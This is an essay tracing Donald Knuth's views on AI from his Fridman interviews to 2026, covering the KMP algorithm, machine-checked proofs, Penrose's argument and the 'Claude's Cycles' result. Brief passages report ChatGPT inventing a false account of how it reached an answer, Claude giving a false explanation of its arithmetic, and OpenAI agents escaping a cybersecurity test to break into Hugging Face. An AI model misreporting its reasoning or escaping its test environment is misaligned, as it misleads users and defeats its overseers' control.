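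Fridman drew hope for AI from the same thought. Knuth replied that the improvements he knew how to make "require human beings to be rational", and that he was losing confidence that they are. Near the end he described a novel about the approach of the First World War, and said that if he were responsible for people's lives, he would have no confidence in most of his decisions. He thought such questions were probably too hard for any human being. Fridman put his faith in great leaders, and Knuth hoped that "we can enhance their abilities with algorithms". He had objected earlier in the interview to decisions that nobody understands, so presumably he meant algorithms whose advice the leaders could understand.

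### A correct program that nobody understood

Knuth also told a story about correct code that failed because its author hadn't explained it. He was describing the origin of the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm and didn't connect the story with AI, but the story is the best evidence in the interview for his concern.

The problem is to find a word in a long text. The obvious method lines the word up with the start of the text and compares them letter by letter. After a mismatch, it moves the word one place along and starts again, rereading letters of the text. Jim Morris noticed that this rereading is unnecessary.

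Suppose you are looking for "abracadabra" in the text "abrabracadabra". The first four letters match, but the fifth letter of the text is b, where the word has c. The obvious method goes back to the second letter of the text. Morris's method uses the fact that the matched "abra" ends with the same letter it begins with. That last a could be the start of the word, so the method next compares the b with the word's second letter. They match, and so do all the letters after them. A small table, worked out from the word alone, gives where in the word to resume after each possible mismatch.

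If the text is a million a's and the word is 999 a's followed by a b, the obvious method makes about a billion comparisons and Morris's makes about two million.

In Knuth's telling, Morris put the routine into system software at Berkeley without explaining it, and several months later somebody thought it looked wrong and removed it. *Fast Pattern Matching in Strings*, which Morris and Knuth published with Vaughan Pratt in 1977, gives a slightly different account. In it, Morris wrote the routine in the summer of 1969 for a text editor on a CDC 6400 computer. His colleagues found it too complicated to understand, and their "gratuitous" fixes left it a "shambles". The paper is probably more reliable, since Knuth was recalling events from half a century earlier. A search that never goes back can look as though it would miss something, and in both versions people damaged a correct program because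 they couldn't see why it was correct.

Knuth reached the same algorithm from the opposite direction, starting with a surprising theorem that Stephen Cook had proved about a very limited kind of machine. The machine can move back and forth along its input, but its only other memory is a stack, and it can read only the top item. Cook showed that if such a machine can recognize a pattern at all, however slowly, an ordinary computer can do it in a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. Knuth applied the theorem to a problem about palindromes for which he couldn't think of a fast program. Cook's proof included a way to construct one, so Knuth worked through every step of the construction. After several hours he saw what made it fast and could write a simple program.

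Cook's construction gave Knuth a method that was certain to work but that he did not understand. He came to understand it by taking it apart. People could do the same with AI-written code if they are willing to take the time.

A tutorial from the French research institute Inria has since done this neatly for Morris's routine. It starts with the obvious search program and changes it in small steps, each of which preserves its behaviour, until it becomes the fast one. A reader who follows the steps learns where the table comes from, which a proof of correctness alone might not reveal.

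### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

Floyd's question now has a partial answer. Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property, in a form a computer can check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the firm Theorem in which the company's model Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. People had written most of the code long before.

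The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests. Each proof shows that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. Testing could never cover them all, because there are about 2 to the power of half a billion such inputs.

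OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that a compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total at 180 million lines. Reading them all at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take seventeen years. A program checks them instead. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

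Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had already argued that he would much rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, is more explicit that the proof replaces our own understanding of the code. He says AI agents "leave a hole in our understanding" of the programs they write, so we need some other assurance that the programs are correct.

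That assurance covers only the property somebody wrote down. Suppose you require only a proof that a sorting program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because you forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that nobody needs to review the proofs, but somebody must review the definitions and the model of the machine. He would like people to name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified". According to OpenNET, the proofs in Anthropic's project don't cover problems with parallel threads, code loaded at run time, or misbehaving hardware.

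In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model translate a software kit into Lean and got sixteen sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs are real and welcome the news, but say that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They argue that writing the right specification has become the hard part. Their employer sells help with writing specifications, but the sorting example suggests they are right.

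In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. To find out whether the description matched standard Python, the team compared the two on more than 1.7 million random programs. They agreed on 99.95%, which leaves roughly 850 differences, all known edge cases. The proof was complete, but the evidence that the description matched Python was the kind Fridman had given in his answer, a lot of examples where it did a good job.

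A checked proof therefore establishes correctness in a stated respect, but only someone who studies it gains understanding from it. The same is true in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in eleven days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof took 129 pages, and a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true will still start with it.

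Correctness alone would weaken part of Knuth's argument, since people can safely build next year's system on a component they don't understand if it has the right proven properties. It would also have helped Morris, because the checker would have rejected his colleagues' fixes. But it does little for the two sides in a dispute. A loan program can be free of memory errors and still refuse the wrong person, and nobody has a formal definition of who should get a loan. Control failed more literally in July 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR described the incident that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

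### Penrose's argument about the mind

Fridman also asked whether the human mind is more than a computation. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks it is. His main argument, which he made in books from 1989 and 1994, rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Take any formal system F, meaning a set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply mechanically, and suppose it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, it could also confirm that it had done so, and would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true. Penrose's argument then runs roughly as follows:

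1. Suppose that some system F captures everything human mathematicians can establish about arithmetic.
2. We know that our methods of proof are sound, so we know that F is consistent.
3. We can therefore see that G is true.
4. F cannot prove G.
5. We can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step, so no such F exists.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument, is an objection to the second step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, we would have to know that F is consistent. Gödel also showed that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, so if we are such a system, we cannot prove ours either. We may be sure of it anyway, but careful people have been wrong about consistency. In 1902 Gottlob Frege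 was about to publish the second volume of his logical foundation for arithmetic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in it.

Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle. F then describes ideal mathematicians, and it is hard to see how real mathematicians could be certain about them. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that assuming we know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about computers.

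These replies defeat the argument without showing that the mind is a computation, so Knuth had good grounds for not taking a side. He told Fridman that he could say yes or no but had no reason for either, and compared the question to asking how many angels can dance on the head of a pin. He also didn't want anybody to believe something just because he was smart and had said it. He doubted that Penrose had a proof and recalled that the AI pioneer John McCarthy was unimpressed.

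Knuth first called the matter "something that we'll never know". When Fridman objected that science might explain the mind one day, Knuth said that was absolutely possible. He did not think it mattered whether machines can think, and was more interested in the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the prime numbers. He added that consciousness might be understood someday, but the last time he checked it was 200 years away.

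When Fridman asked about the meaning of life, Knuth said he believed that God exists, although he had no idea what that meant. He said there was something beyond human understanding, and "it might be some AI".

### Competing thoughts and the Game of Life

Knuth declined to give a verdict, but he did say which account of consciousness he liked best. In that account, survival of the fittest goes on continually in our brains. He gave his own talk with Fridman as an example, in which all the things he might say next were competing and the winner affected his next sentence.

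This explains how a mind might settle on one thought, but not why having the thought feels like anything. If that process were enough for consciousness, a language model would be conscious too, because it scores every possible next word, picks one, and lets it affect what follows. Few people would call it conscious for that reason alone.

Fridman added that the messy contest might produce a tidy story for us to believe afterwards, and compared this to literate programming. Knuth agreed, then said he preferred to talk about things he had some expertise in.

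He had nevertheless followed the research. At a symposium about twenty years earlier, neurologists had reported that the brain begins an action before the person is aware of deciding on it. In the best-known experiment, Benjamin Libet's from 1983, volunteers flicked a wrist whenever they liked and noted the position of a moving spot when they first felt the urge. Brain activity began to build about half a second before the movement, but the urge came only about a fifth of a second before it. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed instead that the early activity is random fluctuation that happens to reach a threshold, which would mean that the brain has not yet decided when the activity begins.

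Knuth also mentioned the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou, who had proposed a kind of machine language for the brain. Its basic objects are groups of neurons that fire together, and its instructions copy, link and merge these groups. Knuth thought a big breakthrough was possible because researchers can write programs in this language and compare them with experiments. He did not object to studying the mind as a computation once somebody had made the question precise.

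Knuth had said in 2019 that Conway's Game of Life helped him think about free choice, and he now called this the most important thing about the game. The game is deterministic, so the starting grid fixes everything that follows. Yet five live cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal, although none of the rules are about movement. Knuth found it hard to believe that anybody who has had children could reject free will, but he did not try to reconcile free will with determinism.

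The Game of Life shows that a deterministic world need not be predictable, although people often confuse the two ideas. Because Life can simulate any computer, no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. There are shortcuts for many patterns, and Knuth praised one by Bill Gosper that runs the game thousands of times faster by storing the results for blocks of cells it has already computed. In general, though, you have to run the game and watch. This unpredictability doesn't amount to freedom, since a glider has no reasons for going where it goes. Many philosophers think a choice can be free in a deterministic world if it comes from the person's own reasons, but Knuth did not say whether he agreed.

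Knuth recalled that Conway had wondered whether it was immoral to shut off the computer once a game of Life had become particularly interesting. Anyone who had kept the starting pattern could have rerun the game and got exactly the same history.

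## What happened to these judgments from 2023 to December 2026

On 7 April 2023 Knuth gave ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot, an oral examination of the kind Turing had imagined. He had thought up twenty questions while cycling home the day before, and a graduate student typed them in. He only wanted to see what form the answers would take. Knuth (2023) later posted the questions and answers online with his comments, which he had written for Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica.

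Knuth thought ChatGPT's prose was better than 99% of what people write, but its facts were less reliable. When the student asked how many chapters Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* has, ChatGPT said 51, in three titled parts of 18, 17 and 16. The book has 77. The invented figures add up, and Knuth wrote that hardly anyone who didn't know the book would doubt them. Asked why Mathematica gives the wrong value for a certain binomial coefficient, ChatGPT replied that Mathematica returns 0 and that this is incorrect. Mathematica actually returns 1, and Knuth holds that 0 is correct.

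The sixth question was where in Japan the sun would be directly overhead on 4 July. ChatGPT chose Kagoshima, but one of Knuth's correspondents pointed out that the city is about eight degrees too far north for the sun ever to be directly overhead. The next question was "Why did you say that?", and ChatGPT answered that it had entered the date into a solar calculator. Knuth gave this answer top marks because he was testing whether the program could tell what "you" and "that" meant. But a working solar calculator would not have given Kagoshima, so ChatGPT almost certainly invented the explanation too. Claude also gave a false explanation when Anthropic's researchers asked it how it had added 36 and 59.

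Knuth concluded that he would leave such research to others and work on ideas that are "authentic and trustworthy". He told Wolfram that the subject was important but "emphatically not for me". A month later he asked Wolfram whether a short function using one particular Mathematica operator could convert hexadecimal numbers. Wolfram suggested a different method, then gave the question to GPT-4, a newer model, which wrote one line using that operator. Knuth called it the best possible answer.

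### Three routes through a grid

Less than three years later, a new result changed his tone. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth 2026), a short note first dated 28 February, describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. He had come across the problem while writing about Hamiltonian cycles for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*.

The problem has m³ points, each labeled with three digits i, j and k that run from 0 to m−1. Three one-way arcs leave each point, one for each digit. Each arc raises its digit by 1, or returns it to 0 if it is already m−1. The task is to divide all 3m³ arcs into three Hamiltonian cycles.

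Dividing the arcs among the three routes is easy, but the routes tend to close before they reach every point. A route that always raises i returns to its start after m steps, so for m = 3 this rule gives nine separate loops of three points each, while a Hamiltonian cycle has to pass through all 27 points. The three arcs at each point can be assigned to the three routes in six ways, so there are 6²⁷, or about 10²¹, combinations for m = 3 alone.

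Knuth had solved m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. Knuth wanted a single rule for every m above 2. Stappers gave the problem to Claude in Knuth's exact words.

### Thirty-one explorations

Claude worked by writing small programs, running them and recording the results. It needed 31 of these "explorations" and about an hour.

The early explorations tried simple formulas, which failed, and a search through all the combinations, which was too slow. Every arc raises i + j + k by 1, so exploration 15 grouped the points into m layers by the remainder when that sum is divided by m. Every route goes through these layers in order. Claude then turned to simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. This found solutions for particular values of m but no general rule, and Claude wrote "Need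 pure math" in its notes after exploration 25.

In exploration 27, Claude came close by rotating the coordinates of one route to make three, which clashed at only 3(m−1) points. But in exploration 29 it showed that many plans of this type could not work. In exploration 30 it went back to a solution that the random search had found in exploration 20 and saw that the choice in each layer depended on only one digit. In exploration 31 it turned this pattern into a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

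The rule for the first route is short. Let s be the remainder when you divide i + j + k by m.

- If s = 0, raise i when j = m−1, and otherwise raise k.
- If s is between 0 and m−1, raise k when i = m−1, and otherwise raise j.
- If s = m−1, raise k when i = 0, and otherwise raise j.

For m = 3, the route starts at 022. The digits add up to 4, so s = 1. Since i is not 2, the rule raises j, which goes from 2 back to 0 and gives 002. Then s = 2 and i = 0, so k goes from 2 back to 0, which gives 000. Then s = 0 and j is not 2, so k goes up to 1, which gives 001. The route returns to 022 after 27 steps. The other two routes leave 022 by the other two arcs, to 122 and 020.

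Knuth reports that Stappers had to restart Claude when it stopped on random errors, which lost some earlier results, and had to keep reminding it to record its progress. The coaching Knuth describes for this part of the work was about record-keeping, so the mathematical ideas appear to have been Claude's. Stappers then tested the program for every odd m from 3 to 101. It succeeded in all fifty cases, the largest of which has more than a million points.

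### What Knuth added

Fridman had offered many good examples as evidence that AI-written code works, and Stappers now had fifty good examples for the odd case. Knuth thought Stappers was reasonable to consider that case solved, but wrote that "a rigorous proof was still needed" and supplied one himself.

His argument for the first route begins with the digit i. The rule raises i only when s = 0 and j = m−1, and only one point for each value of i meets both conditions. The route can therefore leave each block of m² points that share a value of i just once, and it must visit the whole block before leaving.

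In the block with i = 0, the route returns to the layer s = 0 every m steps. Between returns, the rule raises k twice and j the other m−2 times, so k is 2 higher, modulo m, on each return. For m = 5, k takes the values 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1, and the route then leaves the block, having visited all 25 points in five laps of five. For m = 6, the values would be only 3, 5 and 1, and the route would leave with half the block unvisited. The argument for the other blocks differs slightly in its details, and an appendix covers the other two routes.

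Fifty tests had confirmed the rule for odd numbers up to 101. The proof covers every odd number and shows why this rule fails for even ones, which is the kind of understanding Knuth had asked for in 2021.

Knuth then counted how many other solutions of the same kind there are. In Claude's solution, the choice at each point depends only on whether i, j and s are 0, m−1 or something in between. For m = 3, the digits 0, 1 and 2 stand for these three cases, so a solution for the m = 3 grid can serve as a pattern for larger ones. At the point 301 in the m = 5 grid, for example, i is in between, j is 0 and s is 4, the highest value. The corresponding point in the m = 3 grid is 101, where i = 1, j = 0 and s = 2, so the route through the larger grid raises the same digit at 301 as the route through the smaller grid raises at 101.

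Most routes stop working when enlarged this way. For example, one that visits all 27 points for m = 3 returns to its start after visiting only 75 of the 125 points for m = 5. Knuth found that 1,012 of the 11,502 complete routes (Hamiltonian cycles) for m = 3 also work for m = 5, and that 996 of those work for m = 7. These 996 work for every odd m. Of the 4,554 solutions to the whole problem for m = 3, 760 use only routes from the 996, and Claude had found one of these 760.

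Knuth looked at several of the others and saw none nicer. A correspondent who called himself "Exocija" soon found a simpler one by pasting text back and forth between GPT 5.4 and another Claude model. It ignores i altogether and was number 369 on Knuth's own list.

### The Lean check and the even numbers

Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, translated Knuth's proof into Lean and posted the successful check on 4 March. Knuth was glad to have it, "because I've been getting more errorprone lately". The check covers the Lean version of the proof, so it can't catch slips in the printed note. The 6 March version still had m+1 instead of m−1 in one condition for the second route. Knuth corrected this in the 16 March revision, which otherwise changed little.

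Claude had less success with even numbers. Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider had proved in 1982 that there is no solution for m = 2. Claude found solutions for 4, 6 and 8 but no general rule, and by the end it could no longer write and run its own programs properly. In a later session of about four hours, it made better progress after Stappers suggested a Google solver, but it didn't find a complete construction.

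Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to produce a program for even numbers from 8 upwards. He tested it on every even m up to 200 and on some as large as 2,000, where the grid has 8 billion points. The pattern looked too chaotic to prove by hand, so he asked GPT-5.4 Pro for a rigorous proof and some insight into why the program works. The model produced a 14-page paper that Ho did not have to edit, and Knuth called it "apparently flawless". Keston Aquino-Michaels, using GPT and Claude together, found a considerably simpler rule for even numbers.

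All this was in the version of 6 March, less than a week after the first version. A model had found the rule for odd numbers and a person had explained it, whereas a model did both for even numbers. People still chose the question and judged the answer.

### Too many corrections

Knuth (2026) introduced the note on his website's *Recent News* page by writing that "AI" (his quotation marks) had greatly surprised him for the first time. In May he added three more surprises, all improvements that GPT 5.4, coached by Stappers and Tomas Rokicki, had made to a note he wrote in 2020. Aquino-Michaels had also used language models, together with solvers and Lean, to make progress on a problem about self-correcting networks of processors. Knuth and his students had worked on it in 1985 and found it the hardest of about fifty they tried in his seminar.

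A reader named Soojin Nam used Claude to find a serious bug in SPIDERS, a program that Knuth had put online more than twenty years earlier as an especially instructive example.

Knuth knew that. On the same page, he wrote that nobody had reported an error in some of the hardest exercises in his recent volumes. He thought it unlikely that he had got them all right and feared that nobody had checked them. He asked readers to write to him if they had studied one carefully and believed it was completely correct.

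Knuth has long paid $2.56 to the first person who finds each error in some of his books. By November, language models had made his readers so productive that reports were arriving faster than he could read them. Knuth (2026), in *Moratorium*, wrote that his available time was "now less than zero" and announced that he would not look at reports submitted after 25 November until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned.

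Knuth had taken a random sample and found that the vast majority of recent reports repeated earlier ones. According to Faisal, he said that single emails had listed more than 200 errors and that as many as 300 reports had arrived in a day. At five minutes each, 300 reports would take him 25 hours. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) rightly points out that the halt is temporary and that he did not accuse the models of inventing errors.

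A program could probably remove many of the repeats, since matching a report to a list is easier than deciding whether the report is right. But Knuth wants "personal responsibility for getting everything right" and insists on verifying everything himself. In 2021 he had worried that people would accept whatever seemed to work. When he could no longer keep up, he stopped taking reports rather than check them less carefully.

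### The Christmas lecture

On 3 December 2026, eight days after the cut-off, Knuth gave his thirtieth annual Christmas lecture at Stanford, titled "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming". Stanford University's *Donald Knuth’s Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026) describes the new AI tools as "unthinkable five years ago and unreliable a year ago" but now "amazingly helpful". Five years before the lecture was December 2021, three months after his second conversation with Fridman. Knuth planned to talk about his experience with the tools while writing new material and revising the old volumes.

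Faisal reports that Knuth told the audience he had felt the world shifting under his feet in December 2025. Knuth also described an AI agent that had found a deeper error in one of his proofs and suggested a fix. He showed a printout of a rebuke he had sent Wolfram, who had asked him to debug a program written by GPT. Faisal dates the rebuke to 2022, but Knuth's page of April 2023 mentions code that Wolfram had shown him the day before, so 2023 is more likely.

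Knuth is 88, and the time he spends on corrections delays his unfinished books. In *Donald Knuth, Near The End*, a viewer's account of the lecture, hiblick (2026) notes that Knuth has not started volumes five, six and seven.

### The earlier remarks compared

Knuth's 2019 statement that nothing was "coming any closer" to what he would consider intelligence is now out of date. In *Claude's Cycles* he celebrated a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions of generative AI "one of these days". His 1974 doubts about automatic programming look weaker too. Given only a statement of the problem, Claude wrote a program that Knuth had not managed to find in several weeks, though he simplified it afterwards.

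In 2021 Knuth told Fridman that the Riemann hypothesis interested him more than whether machines can think. He could treat mathematics and machine reasoning as separate subjects then, but by 2026 models were solving problems he had come across while writing his book.

Knuth's change of tone hardly affects his complaint that nobody knows what a neural network has learned. He could accept Claude's answer without knowing how the network arrived at it, because he could examine the three routes and prove that they worked. In 2021 he asked Fridman how you know that a program did a good job, and he still acts on that question.

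Knuth has not withdrawn his distinction between real understanding and the illusion of it. He used the word "understanding" more freely in 2023, when he credited ChatGPT with "a great understanding" of recipes but found "surface-only understanding of buzzwords" in its answer about ugly algorithms. In *Claude's Cycles* he writes that the model recognized a structure, realized something and deduced where to look, but never that it understands.

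An examiner would find evidence on both sides. Claude got from a single solution to a rule for infinitely many cases, which a table of stored answers couldn't explain. But it got stuck when the question changed from odd numbers to even ones, as a student might after finding a trick without seeing why it worked. That is weak evidence against Claude, since Knuth had been stuck on both. The evidence for GPT-5.4 Pro is stronger, because it proved why a complicated program works and explained it in a paper that Knuth admired.

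Knuth has partly reversed his statement that the subject was "emphatically not for me". He lectured on it in December, but at the end of *Claude's Cycles* he had asked readers to work on the problem with one another instead of writing to him about it. He wanted to return to his book and to stories he was more qualified to write than "stories about LLMs".
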